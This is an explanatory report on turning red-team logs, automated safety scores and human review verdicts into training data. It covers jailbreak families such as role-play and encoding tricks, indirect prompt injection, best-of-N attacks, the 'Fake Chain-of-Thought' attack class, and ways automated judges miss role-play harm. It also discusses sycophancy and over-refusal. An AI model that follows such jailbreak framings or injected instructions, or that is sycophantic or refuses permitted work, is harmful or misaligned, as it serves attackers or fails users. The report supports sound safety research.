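# Reusing adversarial prompts and review verdicts as training data

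## What gets logged and the ways to train on it

Companies that build AI chatbots keep records of attempts to make their models misbehave. A typical record holds the prompt, the model's answer, a score from an automated check and sometimes a human reviewer's decision. Developers collect these records to find out how safe a model is and to enforce their rules on users. They can also use the records to train the next version of the model.

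Developers hope that training a model on its known failures will stop it from repeating them, and that they can reuse the expensive human work of writing attacks and judging answers. The risks are that the judgements are wrong, that the model learns to resist only the attacks it has already seen, that it starts refusing harmless requests or loses other skills, that a test stops measuring anything once a model has trained on it, and that somebody deliberately plants misleading records in the log.

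### Attacks, and who writes them

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures before others do. The name comes from security exercises in which one team plays the enemy. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it only as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defines it as probing a model for harmful outputs "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs". On that view, training on the results was part of red teaming from early on.

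An adversarial prompt is any input written to make a model break its rules. The writer may be a hired tester, an ordinary user or another language model. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that a user writes to get help the model is trained to withhold. NIST sorts manual jailbreaks by why they work. Some make two of the model's goals conflict. In a role-play attack, for instance, the user assigns the model a character whose behavior would break the rules, so the model can follow the user's instructions only by going against its safety training. Others put the request into a form that the safety training did not cover but the model can still read, such as Morse code, base64 or a less common language.

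An attack family is a group of prompts that share a technique, whatever they ask for. A role-play prompt about phishing and one about explosives belong to the same family, while a phishing request in Morse code belongs to a different one.

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read while it works, and the user is often the victim. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a report on a model built to write such attacks, gives the example of an instruction in an email, web page or code repository that tricks the model into uploading sensitive data to an outside server. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and also has a "direct" kind, in which the user's own text overrides the instructions of whoever built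 the application. Here the term always means the indirect kind.

### From prompt to verdict

According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, staff test each model before release on clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people review the grades as an additional check. After release, Anthropic says, live traffic is monitored by classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to each detect one type of violation. They have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so human reviewers can see only a small fraction of the traffic. According to an older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, rules and thresholds trigger these human reviews, and people also audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

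Anthropic uses some of this in training. It writes that when the checks flag a problem, the safeguards team can work with the teams that fine-tune the model, for example to update the reward models explained below. They can also change the deployed model's standing instructions, which involves no training. Anthropic gives no figures for how often either happens.

A developer can automate checks by giving a general language model the written rules and asking it to judge, instead of training a classifier for one type of violation. OpenAI built the models in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* to classify content against whatever policy the operator supplies, and does not intend them for chat.

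A human reviewer's verdict can be a bare "violation" or "no violation", or it can include a severity. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), by three employees of the data company Scale AI, describes a way to set the severity in cybersecurity cases. Graders score the request before they read the answer, because a harmless answer makes the prompt look innocent and a dangerous one makes the same prompt look malicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, and the two scores together set the severity. A working vulnerability scanner counts as a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user had named a target. Because the same answer can get different verdicts, a verdict in a training set is hard to interpret without its prompt.

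For a real record, field by field, the datasheet that Ganguli and colleagues published with one of the early human red-team datasets is still a good guide. Each entry has:

- the transcript of the conversation
- an automated harmlessness score for the model's side of it
- the size and type of the model under attack
- the tester's own rating, from 0 to 4, of how well the attack worked
- the tester's short description of the plan, with an automated score of its own
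- an anonymous number for the tester, and the platform that supplied them

People who reviewed the transcripts afterwards also tagged a random sample of 1,000 entries by topic. The fields about the model matter because a violation is specific to one model at one time, and that model's successor may not fail on the same prompt, or may fail worse.

One invented record will serve as the running example. A user asks the model to play a character and, in that role, to write a phishing email, a message that poses as a trusted sender to get at somebody's password. The model complies. An automated check gives the answer 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher means more likely to break the rules. That is high enough to send the case to a human reviewer, who enters "violation, severity 2", on a scale that runs from 1 (minor) to 3 (grave). The record now has a prompt, an answer, a score and a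 verdict. (In the dataset of Ganguli and colleagues the automated score runs the other way, with low numbers for harmful answers. Anyone who merges two logs had better check.)

### What the record becomes in training

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but has no settled way of behaving toward a user, so developers shape its behavior with further training. The usual stages are supervised fine-tuning, then reward modeling, then reinforcement learning, which NIST illustrates with InstructGPT, the model family in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022). Logged records can be used at each stage, in a different form each time.

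Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, which makes it more likely to produce those answers. The model imitates whatever answers it is trained on. In the running example, the logged answer is a phishing email, so a person or another model has to write a replacement. The replacement might be a plain refusal, or it might stay in the scene, leave out the usable email and offer to explain how people recognize such messages.

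A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking the better one. The phishing email can be the worse answer, but someone has to provide a better answer. Training then pushes the model, or a scoring model, toward that answer and away from the phishing email.

A reward model is a separate model trained to score any answer. Developers usually train it on preference pairs, but they can also use verdicts on single answers. Users don't interact with it. After training on thousands of verdicts, it can score answers that no reviewer has seen.

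In reinforcement learning, the assistant answers a prompt and receives a score for its answer, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. When the score comes from a reward model trained on human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The log supplies only the prompts at this stage, and nobody has to write example answers for the assistant to copy. Developers can then attack the newly trained model, log what they find and train again.

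| Training method | What the example record becomes | What happens to the logged phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The role-play prompt with a new, acceptable answer to imitate | A new answer replaces it |
| Preference pair | The role-play prompt with two answers and a label | It stays, as the worse answer |
| Reward model | A judged case: this answer to this prompt should score low | It stays, as an example of a low score |
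| Reinforcement learning | The role-play prompt alone, as practice | It drops out; the model writes fresh answers |

The term "adversarial training" covers all of these methods, as long as the model trains on attacks to learn to resist them.

The uses in the table depend on separating the parts of the record. A developer can reuse the prompt and discard the answer. A verdict can teach a reward model to recognize a bad answer without any model learning to imitate it. If the developer instead fine-tunes an assistant on the whole record, the assistant learns to write phishing emails for anyone who frames the request as role-play. Ganguli and colleagues warn in their datasheet that the data that can make models safer could also train models that produce more harmful responses.

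However, the reviewer's verdict in the example, "violation, severity 2", and the 0.83 apply only to the original answer. If a developer pairs the prompt with a new answer, that answer needs its own judgement. A refusal, for example, would violate nothing, even though the prompt is just as hostile.

### Two numbers to keep apart

The usual measure of how well a model resists attacks is the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts, or of attempts, that produce a rule-breaking answer. These two rates can differ widely. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset for training models to obey the right party when instructions conflict. It reports a test of that training in which 127 remote workers attacked OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, refining their attacks as they went along. They succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks but only 1.5% of their attempts, because they made about 33 attempts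 per task on average. Against the version that had gone through the training, the figures were 11.7% of tasks and 0.4% of attempts, although attackers made about 52 attempts per task. The rate per attempt makes a model look safer, but the rate per task seems more useful to a developer who expects persistent attackers.

The choice of prompts and judge matters as much. In a large jailbreak evaluation, Chu and colleagues found their highest success rate, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the political activities category. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that the prompts in that category did not properly represent what the company's policy forbids. An evaluation that counts helpful answers to harmless prompts as failures does not measure whether jailbreaks work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that even within a single benchmark, conclusions can change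 depending on how many attempts the evaluator counts, how it combines them and who judges them.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so developers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of acceptable requests. The problem is acute in cybersecurity because defenders use the same tools as attackers. Oathout and colleagues count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, and they write one topic in four versions to see whether the model's caution rises with the risk. The prompts that provoke over-refusal are often benign lookalikes, harmless requests with the wording or framing of an attack. In a lookalike of the running example, a bank's security trainer might ask the model to play a suspicious customer so that new staff can practice explaining what phishing is. The request has the same role-play and the word "phishing". A model trained on too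 many records like the example, and none like the trainer's request, could easily refuse it.

### Training the assistant or training a filter

A developer can also use the same records to train a separate filter that reads the assistant's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful. This is easy to confuse with the uses above, but it doesn't change the assistant itself.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the best-known filters of this kind. The first prototype refused too much, but an updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%. Anthropic reports that the first generation cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. The training data was synthetic, generated from written rules about what is allowed and what isn't, but logged records can be added later. A passage from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, provides for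 regular updates to the classifiers with data from monitoring, bug bounties and red teaming.

*AgentRedBench* (2026) uses attack logs to train a filter for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The filter checks what each tool sends back and blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. Its training data combined 660 attack examples from red-team runs with 3,070 harmless ones. No one had to write better answers, because training a filter requires only a label for each example. In the running example, the verdict "violation" could serve as that label. Training the assistant is harder because it has to learn what to say instead.

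Developers mostly train the model and also add safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures. In the human attacks on GPT-5-Mini that *IH-Challenge* reports, adding an output monitor to the trained model further lowered the success rate per task, from 11.7% to 7.1%. Attackers also made fewer attempts per task, about 43 with the monitor compared with 52 without it, so part of the drop may come from less effort, though the success rate per attempt fell as well. The trained model has to be measured separately to tell how much it learned, because the 7.1% also reflects the monitor's effect.

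## Which records may be used and which are worth using

Before training on the phishing record, a developer has to find out whether it is allowed to. If a hired tester wrote the prompt, the tester's contract should determine that. If a customer wrote it, permission depends on the product, the customer's settings and sometimes whether an automated check flagged the conversation.

### Consumer conversations

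Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use consumer conversations to improve their models, and all let people opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out covers new conversations, and the company does not train on Temporary Chats. In a March 2025 version of its privacy page for the Gemini apps, Google tied human review and training to a single activity setting, so turning it off stopped both for future conversations.

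Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes training on chats as something users choose to allow. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the same rule as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms permit training unless the user disables the setting.

Anthropic's rules contain an exception that is important for attack records. If a safety check flags a conversation, Anthropic may use it to improve how it detects violations, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team", even if the user has opted out of training. ConductAtlas therefore concludes that opting out is not a complete guarantee. It also reports that the exception is in the version of the privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026.

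That wording suggests filters and other detection tools. However, in a separate notice on training, Anthropic lists flagged inputs and outputs among its sources of training data without limiting them to the safeguards team's models. The notice says Anthropic may use the same material at more than one stage of training, and again for newer models. One of the stages it describes is making the assistant itself helpful and safe. The notice therefore seems to allow training Claude on a flagged chat, while the help article mentions only models used to police Claude's users. A user would have to read both documents closely to notice this difference.

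In its *Europe privacy policy*, dated August 2026, OpenAI says it trains on what people share if they have training enabled or send feedback. It lists preventing fraud and misuse as a separate purpose. Its examples of that purpose are monitoring and keeping information about accounts that break the rules, and they don't mention training models. OpenAI may keep rule-breaking content after the user deletes it.

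Conversations can also enter the training data through feedback buttons. When someone presses thumbs up or down in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation, removes the link to the user's ID and may train on it. A thumbs-down on the phishing email would in effect be a small review verdict, but the reviewer would be untrained and might be acting out of resentment.

### How long the records last

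The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for businesses, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*; OpenAI's developer documentation; and Google's page for the Gemini apps. An automated assessment by Terms.Law from June 2026 gives the same periods for Google.

| Company | Type of record | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Consumer chat, with training allowed | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
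| Anthropic | Flagged chat, consumer or business | Text up to 2 years, automated scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic | Ordinary traffic from developers' own software | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring log of the same kind of traffic | Up to 30 days by default |
| Google | Consumer chat that a human reviewer has read | Up to 3 years, even after the user deletes it |
| Google | Consumer chat with the activity setting off | 72 hours |

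Anthropic may keep a score five years longer than the conversation it belongs to. After two years, it could still have the 0.83 from the phishing record but not the prompt or the answer. The score would still be useful for abuse statistics, but nobody could train a model on it alone.

Deleting a chat also does not undo earlier uses of it. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat in future training, but the chat stays in training runs that have already started and in finished models. Google keeps reviewed chats even after the user deletes them, because it stores them separately from the user's account.

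### Business customers

Business contracts are much stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not train on business customers' data without permission, and Google says the same of its Workspace products. On the Gemini API, Google's service for software developers, Google may use prompts from the free tier to improve its products, but not prompts from the paid tier, according to ConductAtlas. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* apply the paid tier's data rules to developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom even when they pay nothing.

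Some businesses go further and ask for zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers after responding. This conflicts with safety monitoring, because some attacks only show up across many requests. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, a rule described in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. But under the same policy, it may not train on retained data, including flagged records, without the customer's express permission.

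Both companies have since designed systems that monitor traffic without collecting it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's requests. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the customer can store the data in its own cloud account and receives the flags directly, and Anthropic's staff do not need to review them.

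OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers, after written notice, to investigate severe risks. Normally, though, if someone at a bank triggered a severe alert for fraud, OpenAI would learn of the alert but never see the role-play that triggered it. Businesses increasingly give models access to email, code and payments, so their logs probably contain some of the most instructive prompt injections, but those are the records developers are least likely to get.

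### European law and the people named in a prompt

In Europe, a company needs a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests", a basis that does not require the user's consent, though the user can object.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed this in a December 2024 opinion on AI models in general. A company can rely on legitimate interest if its interest is lawful and specific, it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The Board gave using AI to improve cybersecurity as an example of an interest that may qualify, which seems to favor training on attack logs. It also considers how people could reasonably expect their data to be used, and it warned that unlawful training can affect whether the finished model may lawfully operate.

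Attack logs often contain the names of people who never used the product. Someone who asks for a phishing email may paste in the target's name, employer and a message from the target's boss. The attacker accepted the terms of service and might reasonably expect the company to keep evidence of abuse, but the target never accepted those terms or expected the company to keep their information.

A model can also memorize such details and repeat them to a stranger. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by sampling its output. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. This is also a legal question, because under the Board's opinion a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people from it or extract their data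 by querying it.

Developers try to reduce the risk before training. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data. In its training notice, Anthropic adds that removing repeated passages can make a model less likely to reproduce its training text. That remark is about pre-training, where any one passage is a tiny part of the data. A fine-tuning set of attack prompts is far smaller, and a developer may train on it several times, so a name in it could be repeated much more often.

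The obvious precaution is to replace real names with invented ones. Deleting them is worse, because a reviewer who follows the grading method Oathout and colleagues propose may have based the severity rating on the named target, and the rating no longer fits the prompt once the name is gone.

### What the log leaves out

A log is not a representative sample of attacks, because testers try techniques they know on assigned topics and tend to return to whatever worked last time. The dataset from Ganguli and colleagues identifies each tester by an anonymous number, which lets a developer check how much of the log comes from one person's habits.

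In live traffic, a conversation usually enters the log because a filter flagged it. A family of n attacks, of which the filter detects a share d, therefore adds n × d records to the log. If users send 1,000 role-play attacks and 1,000 Morse-code attacks in a month, and the filter catches 90% of the first and 10% of the second, the log will contain 900 role-play records and 100 Morse-code records. Role-play will look like the far bigger problem, although 900 of the 1,000 attacks that got past the filter were in Morse code. Training on these records in proportion to their numbers would teach the model most about the attacks that the filter already stops.

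A developer that knows d for each family can correct for it by counting each Morse-code record nine times as heavily as each role-play record. To estimate d, though, reviewers have to look for attacks in a random sample of the conversations the filter did not flag. Attacks may be very rare there. If one in 10,000 of these conversations contains an attack, reviewers have to read about 10,000 to find one.

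Privacy rules make this harder still. For the business data it retains under its 30-day rule, Anthropic lets no employee read conversations by default, and its example of an event that can open them to review is an automated flag. That is good for customers, but it means that people mostly check the filter's false alarms and seldom its misses. (Reviewers also make mistakes about the conversations they do see.)

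Human attack logs are also usually too small and too repetitive. OpenAI writes that human red teaming yields valuable examples but cannot produce enough of them, or enough variety, for training. It compared human testers with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on a copy of an existing prompt-injection challenge, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The humans found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A log of the human attempts would therefore contain no successful attack for 87% of the scenarios, including many where the model was vulnerable.

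An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a class of attack that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before they answer. It worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI describes the class as novel, and reweighting the records in a log cannot add a class of attack that the log doesn't contain.

### Duplicates, families and balance

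Logs are repetitive partly because some attacks rely on repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, as Anthropic describes it, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. If all of them go into the training set, one persistent user can outweigh every other attacker in the log.

A search for identical prompts misses these variations. A common alternative is to cut each prompt into short overlapping runs of words, then divide the number of runs two prompts share by the number of distinct runs across both. If two prompts have 40 runs each and share 36, they contain 44 distinct runs between them, and their similarity is 36/44, or about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the developer would keep only one of them. This measure doesn't work on text disguised with scrambled spelling or base64, so the developer has to undo the disguise first and record that it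 was there.

Removing duplicates can also remove useful information. A harmless lookalike may differ from an attack by only three or four words, and the model needs to learn from those words. If the deduplication program compares prompts across verdicts, it may discard the lookalike as a copy of the attack. It should compare only prompts that received the same verdict. It should also count the variations it removes, because a prompt that worked on the first attempt is a more serious finding than one that worked on the 300th.

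The next step is to label each prompt's attack family. Similar wording is a poor guide, because a role-play prompt about phishing shares more words with a plain request for a phishing email than with a role-play prompt about explosives. A person or another model has to label the technique separately from the topic, and a prompt that combines several techniques needs several labels.

With the labels in place, the developer can decide how often to draw on each family. One standard method makes a family's share of the training examples proportional to n^α, where n is its number of records and α is a setting between 0 and 1. For a log with three families, the shares come out as follows:

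| Records in the family | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 0.5 | Share at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| 90 | 9% | 22% | 33% |
| 10 | 1% | 7% | 33% |

At α = 1, the training set copies the log, including its biases. At α = 0, every family gets the same share, but in a set of 1,000 examples each of the small family's ten prompts appears about 33 times, and the model may learn those ten wordings instead of the technique behind them. At α = 0.5, each appears about seven times. Writing more prompts for the small family is better than adjusting α.

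The same formula works for topics and languages. Languages probably need the most care, because a filter that works poorly in Zulu will flag few Zulu prompts, and the log will understate how often Zulu speakers write adversarial ones.

Developers also drop prompts that the current model already handles. They sample several answers to each prompt and set aside the prompts that never produce a violation, because a prompt is of little use in reinforcement learning when all of its answers are violations or none are. A few of the old prompts are worth keeping to check that the next model still handles them. Choosing prompts by how often they cause harm also has side effects, including on over-refusal.

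Finally, the developer has to keep some records out of training for testing, and family labels matter here too. A random split sends some of the 900 role-play prompts to training and others to the test, so the model can do well on the test by recognizing a script it has seen with another topic filled in. To find out whether the model copes with an unfamiliar technique, the developer has to keep whole families out of training. The split also has to come before anyone paraphrases or translates the prompts, or a French copy of a test prompt can end up in the training set.

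### A3: from one failure to a training set

A developer can fill the gaps in a log by generating related prompts. The simplest way is to change either the technique or the request and keep the other. In the phishing record, for example, the role-play could be replaced with a scene from a crime novel, or the email with a fake invoice. Each new prompt needs its own answer and verdict.

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) automate the whole process, from one failure to a fine-tuned model. Their system starts with a single example of bad behavior, perhaps found by an auditing tool. A language model describes how the prompt produced the failure, and this description is the first hypothesis. For the phishing record, the hypothesis might be that the model writes deceptive messages when a fictional character asks for them.

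The system then proposes further hypotheses, each differing from an earlier one by at most two changes to the prompt's structure or topic. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful queries, then replaces their harmful parts to make 20 benign ones. Before proposing the next hypothesis, it checks how often the model failed on all the earlier hypotheses and how often the model refused the matching benign queries. Zhang and colleagues ran ten rounds for each type of failure, with five or six hypotheses per round, so one example produced roughly 50 to 60 hypotheses and 1,000 to 1,200 harmful queries, with as many benign ones.

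This has a privacy advantage that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. Only the first example has to come from a real conversation, and the developer can clean one prompt by hand much more thoroughly than 1,000.

The system splits the material 70/20/10 into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a final test. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses. The final test uses hypotheses that are absent from training and differ markedly from those in it, such as the most complicated ones. This applies the rule about keeping whole families out. However, the final test is small, because a tenth of 50 to 60 hypotheses is five or six, or about 100 to 120 harmful queries. A 5% failure rate therefore means five or six bad answers.

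A second agent handles the training, using supervised fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model's weights unchanged. It mixes the safety examples with ordinary prompts and the answers the target model gave to them before fine-tuning, so that the model learns to keep answering such prompts as it did. For 30 rounds, the agent chooses the share of ordinary data, the weight of each hypothesis, the learning rate and several other settings, looks at the results and tries again. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on general ability tests, and as few unnecessary refusals or other overcautious answers as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the answers and is told whether each query is unsafe and what a good answer would look like.

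Zhang and colleagues tried this mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model, with three kinds of failure. The first was sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The second was taking sides on political questions. The third was "nesting" jailbreaks, which combine several simple techniques in one prompt. The benign queries guard against overcorrection. In the sycophancy set, for instance, they are conversations in which the model's first answer was wrong and it should change it.

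The rate of sycophancy fell from 68% to 42% on an outside test, and the score on an outside test of political neutrality, where higher is better, rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. In both cases, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell only slightly, from 52.9% to 52.4%.

These are improvements, but sycophancy is still high at 42%. On the system's own final test, the same kind of training reduced it to 5.3%. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the held-out hypotheses were less novel than intended. The same system generated them, and each began as a small change to an earlier hypothesis. For nesting jailbreaks, the failure closest to the attacks in a red-team log, Zhang and colleagues report results only on their own generated queries.

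They also tested a simpler method that many developers would find natural. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst answers from the model, rewrote those answers and trained on them. On nesting jailbreaks, the resulting model failed on 19% of the harmful validation queries and was overcautious on 8.3% of the benign ones. On the held-out hypotheses, the figures were 12.7% and 0.9%. Both failure rates were well above the 5% target.

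Zhang and colleagues attribute A3's advantage to its adaptive search for new hypotheses and its adjustment of the mix. The comparison changes both at once, along with the selection of hard prompts, so it does not isolate the harm from that selection. It does show that a collection of the worst failures is not automatically a good training set. Training on an existing public sycophancy dataset did worse still and lowered performance on an outside sycophancy test, although Zhang and colleagues used settings they had tuned for their own data.

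The method worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, another small open model. With a random mix of data and the settings that had worked for Qwen, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, an example of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training. To prevent this, the agent gave 85% of the training budget to ordinary data, which left 15% for the safety problem. Sycophantic failures then fell by only a little over 2%, and mistakes on the benign queries by about 6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest including the safety examples in the general post-training data from the start, instead of adding them to a finished model. Developers who build on someone else's finished model usually can't do this.

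## How far automated checks and human verdicts can be trusted

Anyone who trains on a logged record relies on its verdict. That verdict may be wrong because a reviewer or an automated check misclassified the answer. It may also be accurate but address a different question from the developer's, such as whether the user meant harm.

### What a verdict judges

A verdict can apply to the request, the answer or both. In the phishing record both are bad, so the distinction makes little difference. But if the model had refused, only the request would be bad. If a reviewer still entered "violation" because of what the user wanted, and the developer stored that as a verdict on the answer, the refusal would become an example of a bad answer. In a preference pair, it could even be ranked below the phishing email. A reward model trained on many such records would learn to give refusals low scores.

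In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of chatbot conversations that contained adversarial prompts. The raters were asked to judge only the model's answers, but some consistently marked a conversation unsafe when the user was offensive but the model responded safely.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the danger of a question from the safety of the answer in C-SafeQA, a Chinese-language benchmark of 37,660 prompts with answers. A dangerous question followed by a clean refusal counts as safe, while a vague or educational question counts as unsafe if the model answers with usable harmful detail. Translating or encoding a text that already breaks the rules is also a violation, because the user still ends up with the harmful content. A third label, "disputed", covers cases without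 a stable verdict.

A reviewer needs to see the request to judge the answer. For *BeaverTails*, an early example of reusing attack prompts, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took opening questions mostly from the red-team dataset of Ganguli and colleagues, had a small model write new answers and collected new verdicts. Their reviewers judged each question and answer together and marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, so a dangerous question with a good answer could count as safe. Sometimes a single question and answer is not enough to judge, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, and three partial answers may add up to a working tool. Oathout and colleagues therefore score whole conversations.

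### Why most flags can be wrong

A hypothetical log of 100,000 records contains 2,000 violations (2%). An automated check catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless records, so it flags 1,800 violations and 4,900 harmless records. Only 27% of its 6,700 flags are correct, because harmless records outnumber violations by 49 to 1.

Reviewers then read all 6,700 records and are right 90% of the time. They confirm 1,620 of the violations, but they also label 490 harmless records as violations. As a result, 23% of the 2,110 records they label as violations are harmless.

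The check also missed 200 violations, which reviewers never saw, and reviewers wrongly cleared another 180. All 380 are labeled safe in the data. They make up only 0.4% of the records labeled safe, but 19% of all violations in the log. The 200 that the check missed are probably of the kinds it recognizes worst.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. If p is the share of violations in the log, r the share of them that the check catches (its recall) and f the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags, then

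precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

The same check can therefore be nearly useless on one log and quite reliable on another. In C-SafeQA, four models answered 0.93% to 3.35% of plainly worded risky questions unsafely, and 11.68% to 30.05% of disguised ones. The table shows how the check and the reviewers from the example would perform on logs with roughly these rates.

| Violations in the log | Flags that are right | "Violation" verdicts that are right after review |
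|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 62% |
| 2% | 27% | 77% |
| 12% | 71% | 96% |
| 30% | 89% | 99% |

Violations in ordinary traffic may be much rarer. If the rate were one in 10,000, about one flag in 560 would be correct. A developer who measures a check's accuracy on red-team data and then uses the check to label customer traffic will get far more false positives than expected.

The example is also generous to the reviewers. It assumes that they are as accurate on flagged records as on any others, but a harmless record that sets off the check often looks harmful to a person too. (It also leaves out people who give false verdicts on purpose.)

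### How well automated judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common automated judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, so differences between them came mostly from the method. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each, did best, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse.

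Even the JailbreakBench judge had an accuracy of 85.5% on the second set, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have scored 78%, because only 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge's precision was 64.7%. Mu's percentages imply that it flagged 85 answers as jailbreaks, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks.

The judge's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) asked three small models whether an answer complied with a request. Gemma 4 12B labelled 38% of plain refusals as compliant. Ministral 3 8B made no such errors, but it labelled 82% of the answers that gave the user what they had asked for as non-compliant. In a log of adversarial prompts, Gemma would record many refusals as violations, while Ministral would mark most real violations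 as safe.

Davis and colleagues found that one attack's reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which model served as judge. This range probably overstates how much the choice of judge would matter when scoring a finished log, because the judge also took part in the attack and each figure comes from a separate run. They tested only models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger judges may be more consistent.

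Attacks make judging harder. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged during attacks on four open models. By the paper's counts, only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but it also reports that most answers were at the harmless end of the scale, which supports the counts.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

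Automated judges are more accurate on a whole log than in this study, because many answers in a whole log are obvious refusals. The study used only answers that one judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy cases. But a second automated check run only on answers the first one flagged would have a similarly difficult set, so it may add very little.

Repeated attack attempts also produce more false alarms. In the same study, best-of-N jailbreaking made up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 as a success, it will report about ten successes against a model that refused all 10,000 times.

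Several judges handle role-play poorly. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote answers as stories, and people labelled the stories exactly as they had labelled the originals. But the share of unsafe answers that the judges missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. The phishing email in the running example comes from a fictional character, so these judges might well miss it. Long role-plays are probably even harder to judge because the harmful help may be spread over many turns, whereas Davis and colleagues, for example, tested only single answers.

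Judges can also give too much weight to how an answer sounds. A model might say that it cannot write phishing emails and then supply a "sample to watch out for" that is ready to send. A check that searches for refusal phrases would count this as a refusal, and Yang and colleagues warn that specialized safety classifiers may also misjudge such mixed answers. Davis and colleagues describe the opposite error. A user asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices, and the model began with "Certainly" but then explained how to investigate a hacked wallet. The judge called it a successful jailbreak.

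Davis and colleagues avoid some of this by hiding the request from the judge at first. A language model sees only the answer and writes the request it thinks the answer would satisfy, ignoring anything the answer merely repeats or refuses. The model then writes five decoys, which are requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. In five separate comparisons, it chooses whether the reconstructed request, a decoy, or neither matches the original. The answer counts as a violation if the model chooses the reconstruction at least three times. For the attack with the 82-point spread between judges, this method reduced the spread to 12 points.

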